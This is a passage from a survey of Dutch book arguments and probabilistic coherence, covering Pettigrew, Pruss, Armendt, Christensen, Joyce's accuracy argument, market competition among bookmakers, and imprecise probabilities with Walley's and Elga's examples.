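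Option A is better in every case, but the agent prefers B. Pettigrew argues that accepting a Dutch book is wrong because refusing the bets would have been better in every case. This agent makes the same kind of mistake, so the fact that nobody can make a Dutch book against it does little to defend its preference. He proves that an agent that calculates in this way always avoids such choices if and only if its credences equal a probability function multiplied by a constant greater than 0 and at most 1.

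The example depends on dividing the possibilities differently for each option. Pettigrew separates W1 from the other two when valuing A, but W3 from the other two when valuing B. Pruss recommends comparing options over a single division that is fine enough for all of them. The agent would then use its credences in W1, W2 and W3, which are 0.7, 0 and 0. Option A would still be worth 54.6, but B would be worth only 0.7 × 74 = 51.8, so the agent would choose A. With a shared division, an option that is better in every case can't get a lower value than the other option, because no case has a negative weight.

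Pruss doesn't claim that his rule protects everyone, and another of Pettigrew's examples shows how it can fail. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in dry weather. When wind is considered too, the same person has credence 0.2 in windy rain, 0.2 in calm rain, 0.3 in windy dry weather and 0.3 in calm dry weather. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 60 cents according to the first two credences, but only 40 cents according to the other four.

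A bookmaker can exploit this by adding a tiny prize that depends on the wind. It sells the person an ordinary rain ticket for 60 cents, then buys from them a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and an extra cent if it is windy. To value the second ticket, the person has to use the four finer credences, which give

0.2 × 1.01 + 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.405.

The person has paid 60 cents and received 40.5 cents. The rain payouts cancel, so the person loses 19.5 cents, or 20.5 cents if it is windy.

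Pruss reports that an incoherent agent that can't be exploited under his rule seems to always make the same decisions as some coherent agent. Hedden's agent, for example, bets as if it were certain of W1. If this holds in general, incoherent agents are safe from exploitation only when their incoherence doesn't affect their decisions.

Pettigrew also defends the old pricing rule in some cases. Dima and Esther both have credence 0 that it won't rain, but Dima has credence 0.01 that it will and Esther has credence 0.99. Under Hedden's formula, each should be willing to pay up to £1 for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. It surely makes sense for Dima to refuse to pay 99 pence for that ticket when she thinks rain is only 1% likely. But Pettigrew grants that Hedden's formula gives the better answer for someone with credence 0.99 in both a claim and its negation. The old rule would have them pay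 up to 99 pence for a £1 ticket on the claim, even though they are just as confident of losing as of winning.

He therefore considers letting incoherent agents use either method. They would then be permitted, but not required, to accept every bet in a Dutch book, and he thinks anyone whose credences permit this is irrational. But an agent that always chose the safer method would not lose money to the two-ticket book.

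### Competition among bookmakers

We have assumed so far that a single bookmaker can charge the most that the agent will pay. Suppose instead that several bookmakers want to sell the two rain tickets to the agent with credences of 0.51 and 0.51. One of the tickets will win, so each pair costs a bookmaker $1. A bookmaker who asks $1.02 for the pair will lose the sale to one who asks $1.01, and competition should push the price down to $1. At that price, the agent loses nothing. In the same way, rival bookmakers would bid up the price of the juror's two tickets from $0.70 to $1.

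In *Safety in Markets* (2007), David Laibson and Leeat Yariv prove a related result for consumers with unusual preferences, including preferences that change over time. A monopolist could exploit these consumers, but in a competitive equilibrium none of them makes a series of trades that simply leaves them with less than they started with. The theorem doesn't directly cover incoherent credences, but undercutting protects the agent with the rain tickets for much the same reason.

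Competition protects the agent only if rival bookmakers can reach it cheaply. If processing each pair of tickets that pays $1 costs two cents, the price won't fall below $1.02, so the agent still loses at least two cents. The fragmented agent with different prices at work and at home is also at risk if only one bookmaker can visit it in both places. Competition also doesn't protect an agent that is coherent but badly wrong about the weather, because it will still buy tickets that are unlikely to pay.

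### Traders with inaccurate beliefs

Over time, traders with inaccurate beliefs may lose their money to traders with more accurate ones. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance of rain every day, whatever happened the day before. Each morning, two traders divide all their money between rain and no-rain tickets in proportion to their credences. One has credence 0.6 in rain and the other 0.5. A winning ticket pays $1, and the price of each kind of ticket, in dollars, is the fraction of all the money spent on that kind, so the winning tickets always pay out exactly what the traders spent.

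Each rainy day multiplies the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Ten days with six rainy and four dry would multiply it by 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.22. At that rate, if the traders started with equal wealth, the accurate one would have more than a thousand times as much as the other after a year. Their shares of the money change in the same way as a Bayesian's credences in the hypotheses that the chance of rain is 0.6 and that it is 0.5.

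Both of these traders are coherent. Suppose the accurate trader leaves and an incoherent one arrives, with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. This trader puts about 54.5% of its money on rain, which is closer to the true chance than 50%. Over the same ten days, its wealth grows by about 15% relative to the coherent trader's. Traders in this market gain by betting close to the true chances, and an incoherent trader can do that better than a coherent one. This fits Konek's view that credences are useful in practice because they guide agents toward actions with good results, a benefit that a measure of exploitability doesn't capture.

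Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) proved much more general results about which traders survive. They assume that traders maximise expected utility, so their theorems compare coherent traders whose beliefs differ in accuracy. The central results also assume that traders can bet on every possible outcome and are equally patient, and that the economy's total wealth stays within limits. Under these conditions, traders whose beliefs stay further from the truth than their rivals' eventually lose almost all their share of the wealth.

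More accurate forecasts don't guarantee that a trader gains wealth relative to others. In the rain market, if the accurate trader spent 3% of its money on living expenses each day and the other spent nothing, the accurate trader's wealth would fall by about 10% relative to the other's every ten days. Blume and Easley also show that when traders can't bet on every outcome, those with correct beliefs may be the ones who lose out.

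### Does competition make agents coherent?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems that can improve themselves will tend to become rational in the economist's sense, because inconsistent choices waste resources they could use to pursue their goals. Applied to beliefs, his argument suggests that a capable agent will notice that its incoherent credences could cost it money and will correct them before competitors take advantage.

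In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley objects to arguments of this kind. He says no theorem shows that agents must either act as expected utility maximisers or be liable to choose a course of action that is worse in every case than some available alternative. His main examples concern preferences. An agent that can't rank some of its options can avoid such losses by remembering which options it has turned down and never choosing anything it likes less than one of them.

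An agent with inconsistent credences can also avoid a loss if it keeps track of the tickets it holds and lowers its price for the second rain ticket accordingly. A bookmaker then gains nothing by selling it the pair, so the threat of this book gives the agent no reason to change its credences.

Under this policy, the agent has to check each new trade against all the tickets it holds, which can take a lot of computation because the number of possible outcomes grows quickly with the number of claims. Making its credences coherent may be just as much work, but an agent that trades constantly could do that once and rely on the result until its evidence changed. An agent that rarely bets might find it easier to check each trade.

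## What a sure loss shows about the beliefs

An agent that keeps track of its tickets can refuse the second rain ticket and lose nothing, but its credences in rain and no rain still add up to 1.02. Many defenders of the betting argument think this is the real fault, and that the bets only reveal an inconsistency that exists whether or not anyone bets. They therefore consider the practical objections to the argument irrelevant. These defenders disagree about where the inconsistency lies.

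### One option with two values

Just before his remark about the cunning bettor, Ramsey called it absurd that an incoherent agent's choice would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered". *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt 1993) develops this idea, drawing on Skyrms. Armendt says it is a flaw of rationality to give the same thing two different values at the same time when those values guide one's choices, and he calls this divided-mind inconsistency.

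Suppose Ann and Bob are two of the candidates in an election that only one person can win. An agent has credence 0.3 that Ann will win, 0.3 that Bob will, and 0.5 that one or the other will. A ticket on Ann and a ticket on Bob together pay $1 if either wins, and so does a single ticket on "Ann or Bob". These are two descriptions of one bet, but the agent values it at 60 cents as a pair of tickets and 50 cents as a single ticket. A bookmaker can sell the agent the pair for 60 cents and buy the bet back as a single ticket for 50 cents, so the agent loses the 10-cent difference whoever wins.

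Armendt treats the bookmaker as a dramatic device. The objections that no such bookmaker exists, or that the agent could decline to bet, "attack the drama, but not the situation it illustrates". He does not claim that the flaw in inconsistent credences always matters much. If someone offered the agent a large enough reward for keeping its inconsistent credences, accepting could be rational, but the credences would still be flawed.

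However, an agent can violate additivity without giving the same thing two different values. The agent in the example might pay 30 cents for either ticket alone but only 50 cents for the pair, perhaps because he needs his bus fare and won't risk it on two bets at once. Armendt replies that we can measure payoffs by how much the man values them, which answers the bus fare case. The likeliest remaining reason to value the pair at less than the sum of its parts is a special dread of losing twice. But someone with that dread should also object to doubling the stake on a single ticket, and the betting argument already assumed that credences don't vary with the stakes. Armendt concludes that a critic who appeals to this dread is rejecting the whole idea of a credence as a guide to action, and has not found a fallacy in the argument for additivity.

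This reply doesn't cover an agent that values a pair at more than the sum of its parts. For example, someone might pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones. Armendt grants this, but thinks plausible examples are harder to find.

Susan Vineberg, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch book arguments, gives a different kind of counterexample. Someone who hasn't heard about the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem might have credence 0.9 in it. This is incoherent if the axioms require certainty about all necessary truths, but the person seems to have made one judgement about one claim. Armendt suggests that a ticket on a tautology is equivalent to a gift of $1, so an agent that values the ticket at 90 cents is valuing one thing in two ways. He could say the same about a ticket on the theorem, but the person can't see that this ticket is equivalent to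 the gift without learning about the proof or finding one. Armendt's diagnosis fits the election example much better, since anyone can see that the pair and the single ticket pay the same.

### Odds that credences sanction

Someone who is more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow seems to have made a mistake about the weather, not about what they want. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, therefore thinks that Ramsey and his followers are wrong to locate the fault in how the agent values options. He imagines agents that have beliefs about the world but no preferences. They could not value an option inconsistently, because they would not value anything, but something would surely be wrong with any who thought rain more likely than rain or snow.

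Christensen defends the possibility of such agents against the objection that part of what makes something a credence is its effect on preferences. He replies that credences also typically affect other credences. For example, a high credence in rain normally goes with a high credence in "rain or snow". Incoherence is possible only because this connection can fail, so the connection between credences and preferences can presumably fail too.

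His own version of the argument has three steps:

1. A credence sanctions certain odds as fair. Other things being equal, someone with credence 2/3 in a claim should regard it as fair to stake $200 against $100 on that claim.
2. If someone could use a set of odds to inflict a sure loss, and could work out how by reasoning alone, there is something wrong with those odds.
3. If a single set of beliefs sanctions every one of those odds, there is something wrong with the beliefs.

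The agent doesn't have to bet, or even want to. Its credence would justify calling the bet fair even if the agent were too cautious to stake $200. Christensen offers this as intuitive support for the probability axioms, not as a proof.

The additivity problem arises here too, since two bets can each be fair without being fair together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen responded in 2004 by restricting the first step to "simple agents", who value only money and value every dollar equally. Payoffs add up for these agents, so incoherent credences sanction bets that are sure to lose them money. He then argued that the defect lies in the credences themselves, so the same credences must be defective in anyone who holds them.

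Vineberg objects to this last inference because credences make bets acceptable only in combination with preferences. The argument therefore shows at most that the combination is defective. The same credences might be harmless in an agent that had different preferences.

Christensen could reply that wanting only money is not inconsistent, so the fault must lie in the credences. But the argument also needs a rule for turning credences into prices. An agent with credence 0.6 in P and 0.5 in not-P is sure to lose on the two tickets under the usual rule, but not under Hedden's. To insist on the usual rule, Christensen would have to justify it without assuming that credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, and it is hard to see how he could. Vineberg concludes only that if an agent uses its credences to value bets in the standard way, incoherence is a defect in how it evaluates its options.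 A further argument would be needed to show that rationality requires credences to play that role.

### Accuracy instead of money

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, looks for a fault in inconsistent beliefs that has nothing to do with preferences. He agrees with earlier critics that losing money is a practical matter, whereas a theory of knowledge should ask how well beliefs represent the world. An all-out belief is either true or false, but a credence is more like an estimate, which can be better or worse depending on how close it comes to the truth.

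The error of a credence depends on its distance from the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score, a common measure of error, squares these distances. Here we add up the squares for all the claims, although Joyce averages them.

| Credences in P and not-P | Error if P is true | Error if P is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 |
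| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The second pair of credences is more accurate whether or not P is true, so the agent can tell that it is better without knowing anything about P. Philosophers say that the second pair accuracy-dominates the first.

The geometry that produced a Dutch book for any incoherent prices also proves this result. As before, let c be the agent's credences, c\* the nearest coherent ones, S = c − c\*, and w the list of 1s and 0s for some outcome. The squared error of c exceeds that of c\* by

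S·S − 2S·(w − c\*).

We saw earlier that S·(w − c\*) is never positive, so moving to c\* reduces the error by at least S·S in every outcome. The agent with credence 0.3 in A and 0.5 in "A and B" can move both credences to 0.4 and reduce its error by at least 0.02. The Dutch book from the same calculation cost this agent at least two cents.

De Finetti and Leonard Savage had already used squared error in a game with money. A miser receives a dollar, states a number for each claim on a list, and pays back the average squared error in dollars. If she states 0.6 for P and 0.2 for not-P, she pays 10 cents if P is true and 50 cents if it is false. Stating 0.7 and 0.3 instead would reduce those payments to 9 and 49 cents. They chose squared error because, whenever the miser's numbers are incoherent, some coherent numbers would cost her less whatever happens, and because she minimises her expected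 penalty by stating her real credences. A miser cares about any penalty that costs her money, so they didn't have to show that squared error measures inaccuracy. Without the money, an agent has a reason to care about the score only if it does. Joyce therefore sets out six conditions on measures of inaccuracy and proves that, under any measure that meets them, for every incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is more accurate in every outcome.

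With squared error, nothing can dominate coherent credences. If an agent has credence p in a claim and 1 − p in its negation, the squared error it expects from a credence of x in the claim is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

This is smallest when x = p. A coherent agent therefore expects its own credences to be more accurate than any others. That would be impossible if some other credences were more accurate in every outcome.

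### Accuracy and updating

The same calculation gives an argument for conditionalization, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* credits to Greaves and Wallace (2006). Consider the first geologist, whose credence in oil given a positive survey is 0.6 but who plans to stop at 0.4. By her present credences, the expected squared error of her credence in oil after a positive survey is 0.24 if she moves to 0.6 and 0.28 if she moves to 0.4. She gives a positive survey a credence of 0.5, so her plan adds 0.02 to her expected error overall. In general, for a conditional credence c, a planned credence q and a credence p in the evidence, the plan adds

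(c − q)² × p,

whereas the sure loss in Lewis's betting argument was (c − q) × p.

The proof works for any accuracy measure under which coherent credences have the highest expected accuracy when the expectation is calculated from those same credences. When the geologist considers only the outcomes with a positive survey, the weights she gives them are proportional to her conditional credences. Those conditional credences are coherent, so according to her present credences, adopting them after a positive survey maximizes her expected accuracy.

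This argument relies on her present credences. If the survey is positive and there is no oil, her plan gives the smaller error, 0.16 instead of 0.36. In *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, Pettigrew and Briggs (2018) look for an argument that holds in every outcome by judging the agent's present credences and updating plan together. Pettigrew explains that the pair is irrational if some other credences and plan would together be more accurate, whatever happens.

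We can illustrate this by scoring the geologist's credences in three possibilities. She currently has credence 0.3 in a positive survey with oil, 0.2 in a positive survey without oil, and 0.5 in a negative survey. Suppose an alternative geologist has credences of 0.235, 0.265 and 0.5 in the same possibilities and plans to conditionalize. After a positive survey, her credence in oil would be 0.235 / 0.5 = 0.47. The table shows each geologist's total error, which is the error of her credences before the survey plus the error afterwards.

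| | Positive, oil | Positive, no oil | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our geologist | 0.780 + 0.720 = 1.500 | 0.980 + 0.320 = 1.300 | 0.380 + 0 = 0.380 |
| The alternative | 0.905 + 0.562 = 1.467 | 0.845 + 0.442 = 1.287 | 0.375 + 0 = 0.375 |

The alternative is more accurate in all three cases. But if the geologist kept her present credences and conditionalized on them, her total error after a positive survey with no oil would be 1.70, which is worse than 1.30. The dominance argument therefore shows that her credences and plan are inconsistent with each other, but not that she should change the plan. The argument from expected accuracy does support changing the plan, but only because it takes her present credences as given.

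In *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, Nielsen (2021) found a counterexample to one claim in Briggs and Pettigrew's theorem. This makes their original argument unsound, and Nielsen explored ways to repair the argument. Pettigrew (2020) extended the argument to agents that may become certain of something false, a possibility that Rescorla had raised.

Accuracy and betting arguments don't always lead to the same conclusions. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, derive both coherence and conditionalization from a requirement to minimise inaccuracy, but find that Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence violates that requirement. Skyrms had shown that an agent that follows Jeffrey's rule is safe from a Dutch book. Anyone who replaces the betting argument with an accuracy argument may therefore have to accept different rules for updating.

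### Which measures of error to allow

The main objection to these arguments is that they depend on the measure of error. Suppose we add up the distances themselves instead of their squares. Credences of 0.6 in P and 0.5 in not-P then have an error of 0.9 if P is true and 1.1 if it is false. The coherent credences 0.55 and 0.45 have the same errors, so becoming coherent no longer reduces the error.

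With three possibilities, absolute error can be lower for incoherent credences than for coherent ones. If exactly one of three candidates will win, an agent with credence 1/3 in each has an absolute error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. An agent with credence 0 in all three is incoherent but has an error of 1, whoever wins. Under squared error, the coherent agent does better, with an error of 2/3 compared with 1 for the incoherent agent.

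Joyce's conditions are meant to exclude unsuitable measures of accuracy, and some do so convincingly. One requires accuracy to improve whenever one credence moves closer to the truth and the others stay the same. This rules out calibration, which compares each credence with the proportion of claims held at that credence that are true. Suppose two of four claims are true. An agent with credence 0.5 in all four is perfectly calibrated. An agent with credence 1 in both true claims, and 0.1 and 0 in the false ones, gets a worse calibration score despite being closer to the truth about every claim.

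The condition that absolute error most clearly breaks is harder to defend. It requires that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is more accurate than either. Joyce supports this by describing someone whose credences become less accurate when she raises them, and return to their original accuracy when she raises them again by the same amount. That would be strange, but it only gives a reason to think that the halfway set shouldn't be less accurate, not that it must be more accurate, and absolute error never makes it less accurate. Maher argues in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of the six conditions are implausible, that Joyce's reasons for them fail, and that his result fails without them.

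Later versions of the argument rely instead on strict propriety, the condition that every coherent set of credences must have higher expected accuracy than any other set, when the expectation is calculated using its own probabilities. Squared error satisfies this condition, but absolute error doesn't. Suppose an agent learns that a coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads, and nothing else about it.

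| Credence in heads | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If absolute error were the right measure, the agent would have a reason to become certain of heads, which is the wrong response to a 0.6 chance. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out Joyce's general argument from 2009. For any coherent credences, an agent could learn that they match the objective chances. Those credences would then be the only rational ones, so a good measure should not make the agent expect others to be more accurate.

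This seems a good reply to the objection about absolute error. The condition concerns only how coherent agents assess accuracy, so the reply doesn't assume that incoherent credences are irrational. But it gets its support from the fact that chances obey the laws of probability, and it is less persuasive for claims that have no obvious chances, such as an unproved conjecture in mathematics. Hájek has also objected to Joyce's argument.

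Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, doubt that accuracy is the only epistemic value. Pursuing it may conflict with fitting the evidence. Joshua knows that the coin's chance of heads is 0.2, but he has credence 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. His squared error is 0.68 however the coin lands. The only coherent credences that are sure to do better put heads between about 0.42 and 0.58, and it would be odd to tell him to adopt any of them when he knows the chance is 0.2. Correcting only his credence in tails, to 0.8, gives an error of 1.28 if the coin lands heads, but his expected error, given the known chances, is 0.32. Dominance gives him a reason to give up his present credences, but he needs the evidence to choose new ones.

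The accuracy and betting arguments also share a problem, because both depend on which outcomes we count. In *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, Mahtani considers the claim that George Orwell is Eric Blair. The two names belong to one man, so on a standard view of names the claim is true in every possible world where he exists. If we count only those worlds, someone with credence 0.9 in the claim is sure to be less accurate than someone with credence 1, and is also open to a Dutch book. If we include situations the person can't rule out, neither result follows. Mahtani argues that no way of choosing or combining such interpretations of "outcome" is satisfactory, and concludes that neither theorem can justify any principle of rationality.

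That conclusion seems too strong for the simplest cases. Credences of 0.6 in P and 0.5 in not-P are less accurate than 0.55 and 0.45 on every interpretation that makes exactly one of the two claims true. The choice of outcomes matters much more when an agent fails to recognise a necessary truth than when its credences in a claim and its negation don't sum to 1.

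## Price ranges instead of single credences

The juror with credence 0.3 in guilt and 0.4 in innocence was exploitable because they would buy or sell each ticket at the same price. Suppose the juror will still pay up to 30 cents for a ticket on guilt and up to 40 cents for one on innocence, but won't sell the guilt ticket for less than 60 cents or the innocence ticket for less than 70. A bookmaker who buys both tickets now pays $1.30 to collect $1, and one who sells both receives 70 cents and pays out $1.

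An agent's lower price for a ticket is the most it will pay for it, and its upper price is the least it will sell it for. At prices between the two, the agent declines to trade. If the juror sells a guilt ticket for 60 cents, he gains 60 cents if the defendant is innocent and loses 40 cents if the defendant is guilty. Buying an innocence ticket for 40 cents has the same payoffs. An agent's upper price for a claim should therefore be $1 minus its lower price for the negation.

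De Finetti assumed the two prices are equal. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, credits the idea of separating them to C. A. B. Smith in 1961 and, independently, to Peter Williams in the 1970s. Peter Walley developed it into a general theory in 1991. An agent with a single price may also turn down a bet, but the agents in this theory decline because their opinions don't determine a single price.

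People usually have such opinions because their evidence is thin. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. A credence of exactly 0.54 that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, and thinking faster wouldn't help anyone find a better number.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows how ranges can affect choices. The urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires blue to be more likely than red. For bets that pay $1, someone with a range of 0 to 2/3 for blue, and the same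 for yellow, has lower prices of about 33 cents for red, nothing for blue, 67 cents for "blue or yellow" and 33 cents for "red or yellow". Ranking the bets by these prices gives the common preferences.

### Walley's condition for avoiding sure loss

Since every sale is equivalent to a purchase, we only need to consider what an agent will buy. Take any finite list of bets, with repeats allowed. Let Lᵢ be the agent's lower price for bet i and wᵢ what that bet pays in a given outcome. Walley's condition is that, for every such list, at least one outcome gives

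(w₁ − L₁) + … + (wₙ − Lₙ) ≥ 0.

In other words, no collection of purchases at the agent's own lower prices loses money in every outcome.

Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election. An agent that has prices only for a ticket on each candidate satisfies the condition when its lower prices add up to at most 1 and its upper prices add up to at least 1.

| Ann | Bob | Cat | Result |
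|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.4 | Safe |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.9 | Buys all three for $1.10 and loses $0.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | Sells all three for $0.90 and loses $0.10 |

The ranges in the second row are the widest, so being less definite does not by itself make an agent safe.

An agent avoids a sure loss exactly when some probability function gives every claim a probability within the agent's range for it. For the first row, one such function gives Ann 0.3, Bob 0.45 and Cat 0.25. The proof is similar to that of Rothschild's theorem and uses Farkas's lemma to show that losing bets exist when there is no such function. When each range is a single price, the result is the same as the theorem for single prices.

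Usually many probability functions fit an agent's price ranges, and defenders of price ranges represent the agent's beliefs by the whole set. The agent buys a bet only if the price is no more than the bet's expected value under every function in the set. This agent doesn't meet the Bayesian requirement of a single function, but it is not exploitable.

Walley also defines a stricter condition that he calls coherence, a stronger sense of the word than the one used so far. It requires each lower price to equal the lowest expected value of the bet under any probability function that fits the agent's prices. Miranda illustrates it in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* with Jack, a game-show contestant who will draw a ball from an urn. One prize is worth €10,000 for green, €5,000 for red and nothing for black, and a second is worth nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000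 for black. If Jack pays €5,000 for the first and €5,500 for the second, he spends €10,500 and wins at most €10,000.

Suppose he lowers his buying price for the second prize to €4,000 and decides not to sell it for less than €6,000. Nobody can now exploit him, but his prices are still inconsistent. He is willing to buy the first prize for €5,000. Selling the second for €5,000 would leave him at least as well off as that, whatever the ball's colour, so he should be willing to do it too. By holding out for €6,000, he may miss a good trade.

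The set of probability functions can contain information that the ranges leave out. In Wheeler's example, a soup can may land on its top, its side or its bottom. Two agents can have the same ranges, 0.15 to 0.5 for the top and for the bottom and 0.25 to 0.6 for the side, but different sets of probability functions. They can then set different prices for a bet that pays $1 if the can lands on its side and costs $1 if it lands on its top. One agent would sell this bet for 35 cents, and the other would want 45.

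### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that perfectly rational agents have single credences. Suppose an agent has a range of 0.1 to 0.8 for a claim H, and cares only about money. Someone offers it two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming and that its opinion of H won't change between them.

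| Credence in H | Expected gain from A | Expected gain from B | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $12.50 | −$7.50 | $5 |
| 0.4 | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| 0.6 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| 0.8 | −$5 | $10 | $5 |

An agent with a single credence will always accept at least one bet, because A is favourable at credences below 0.6 and B at credences above 0.4. An agent with the full range may decline A because of the last row and B because of the first, and so get nothing when accepting both would have guaranteed $5. Elga finds this plainly irrational, but admits he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees. He adds that he could construct a similar pair of bets for any agent with a range.

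An agent can avoid the problem by betting according to the midpoint of the range, here 0.45, and so accepting both bets. Elga objects that if the evidence can't justify an exact credence, it can hardly justify an exact price. The rule can also make the agent exploitable, which is worse. The safe ranges in the election have midpoints of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.25, which add up to 1.05, so an agent that bought all three tickets at those prices would lose five cents.

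Another idea is that acting narrows the range. After declining A, the agent would have a range of 0.6 to 0.8 and would then accept B. But if so, putting on a raincoat should make someone more confident of rain, even though they have learned nothing about the weather.

### Planning over the sequence

An agent could instead keep its range and commit in advance to accepting B if it declines A. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Once she has declined A, accepting or declining B has the same consequences for her as if she had never been offered A. He argues that if she could reasonably decline B if it were offered alone, she can also reasonably decline it after declining A. He makes the same objection to the proposal that each refusal is rational but the pair of refusals is not. Resolute choice theorists reply that a rational agent sometimes has to stick to a plan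 even when doing so no longer serves its desires.

Elga seems right about the second decision. By the time Sally considers B alone, she can no longer get the certain $5, and accepting B could cost her $10. If she made a mistake, it was declining A.

Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend a rule that lets her avoid that mistake without committing herself to anything. Under this rule, she ranks her options by their lowest expected value across the functions in her set. If she has accepted A, stopping there has a lowest expected value of −$5, while adding B guarantees $5, so she will add B. If she has declined A, she will decline B too, because its lowest expected value is −$7.50. Looking ahead, she sees that accepting A leads to $5 and declining it leads to nothing, so she accepts. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that this rule escapes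 his argument, but points out that it can make an agent pay to avoid relevant information.

### Is a missed gain as bad as a sure loss?

Other defenders accept that an agent may decline both bets. Isaac Levi thought an agent need not use the same probability function for both choices. Wheeler says that agents with separate buying and selling prices must avoid sure losses but may pass up sure gains. Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), they also point out that a similar argument would show that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which seems to prove too much. Roberts argues in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (2013) that Elga's objection fails if we treat an imprecise credence as a case of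 vagueness.

An agent that declines both bets loses no money, and the person who offered them makes none, so the agent is not exploitable. But it may still be irrational. Pettigrew argued that accepting a Dutch book is a mistake because refusing the bets would have been better in every case. By that standard, declining A and B is also a mistake, because accepting both would have been better in every case. Anyone who wants to condemn the sure loss but excuse the missed gain needs another explanation of why sure losses matter.

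The defence also depends on a cautious rule for accepting bets. Levi's rule lets an agent choose any option that is best under at least one probability function in its set. It adds further conditions, but these sometimes exclude nothing. Suppose the agent with the range of 0.1 to 0.8 is offered a bet that wins $10 if H is false and loses $15 if H is true. It is then unexpectedly offered a second bet that wins $10 if H is true and loses $15 if H is false. The first bet has an expected gain of $7.50 at credence 0.1, and the second has an expected gain of $5 at credence 0.8. Levi's rule would then permit the agent to accept both and lose $5 for certain. An agent that buys only at its lower prices would decline both.

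Accuracy arguments don't easily settle the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that no measure of error can be strictly proper if it scores imprecise credences with a single number.

### Updating a set of probability functions

The standard way to update a set is to conditionalize each function in it separately, dropping any that gave the evidence a probability of 0. Suppose an agent draws a coin from a bag with an unknown mix of fair and double-headed coins, and its range for "the coin is double-headed" is 0.1 to 0.8. As with the earlier bag of coins, two heads multiply each function's odds by four, so the range becomes roughly 0.31 to 0.94. Two more heads raise it to about 0.64 to 0.98.

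If the agent had started with a range of 0 to 1, it would still have that range after any number of heads, because functions that start close enough to 0 stay near 0 and the others cover the rest of the range. Walley thought this was an appropriate consequence of claiming complete ignorance, and noted that a slightly narrower starting range can lead to reasonable conclusions.

Updating in this way protects an agent from a Dutch strategy. Under any function in its original set, every bet the agent now accepts has an expected value of at least zero, and so does every bet it plans to accept after updating. The whole series therefore can't lose money in every outcome.

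The argument requires only that one probability function fit all the agent's prices before and after updating, so some plans other than conditionalizing are also safe. The first geologist lost 10 cents because she planned to sell an oil ticket for 40 cents after a positive survey, when her conditional credence was 0.6. Suppose she had instead planned to pay up to 40 cents for the ticket but sell it only for 70 cents or more. The bookmaker could no longer buy back for 40 cents the ticket it had sold her, and her original probability function would fit all her prices. She would avoid a sure loss without conditionalizing, because she planned to replace her single price with a range.

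### Dilation

Learning something can widen an agent's range, which philosophers call dilation. In Roger White's example, a friend who knows whether some claim X is true paints over the markings on a fair coin. She writes "X" on one side and "not X" on the other, with the true one on the heads side, and tosses the coin in front of the agent.

Before the toss, every function in the agent's set gives heads a probability of 0.5. If "X" lands face up, the coin landed heads if and only if X is true, so each function's new probability for heads equals its probability for X. If "not X" lands face up, the new probability for heads is 1 minus its probability for X. Suppose the agent's range for X is 0.1 to 0.8.

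| Probability of X | Heads, before the toss | Heads, after seeing "X" | Heads, after seeing "not X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The agent's credence in heads goes from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.1 to 0.8 or 0.2 to 0.9. In White's version, the agent knows nothing about X, and its range for heads becomes 0 to 1 whichever side it sees. White thinks this violates Reflection, because the agent knows what its range will be but doesn't have that range now.

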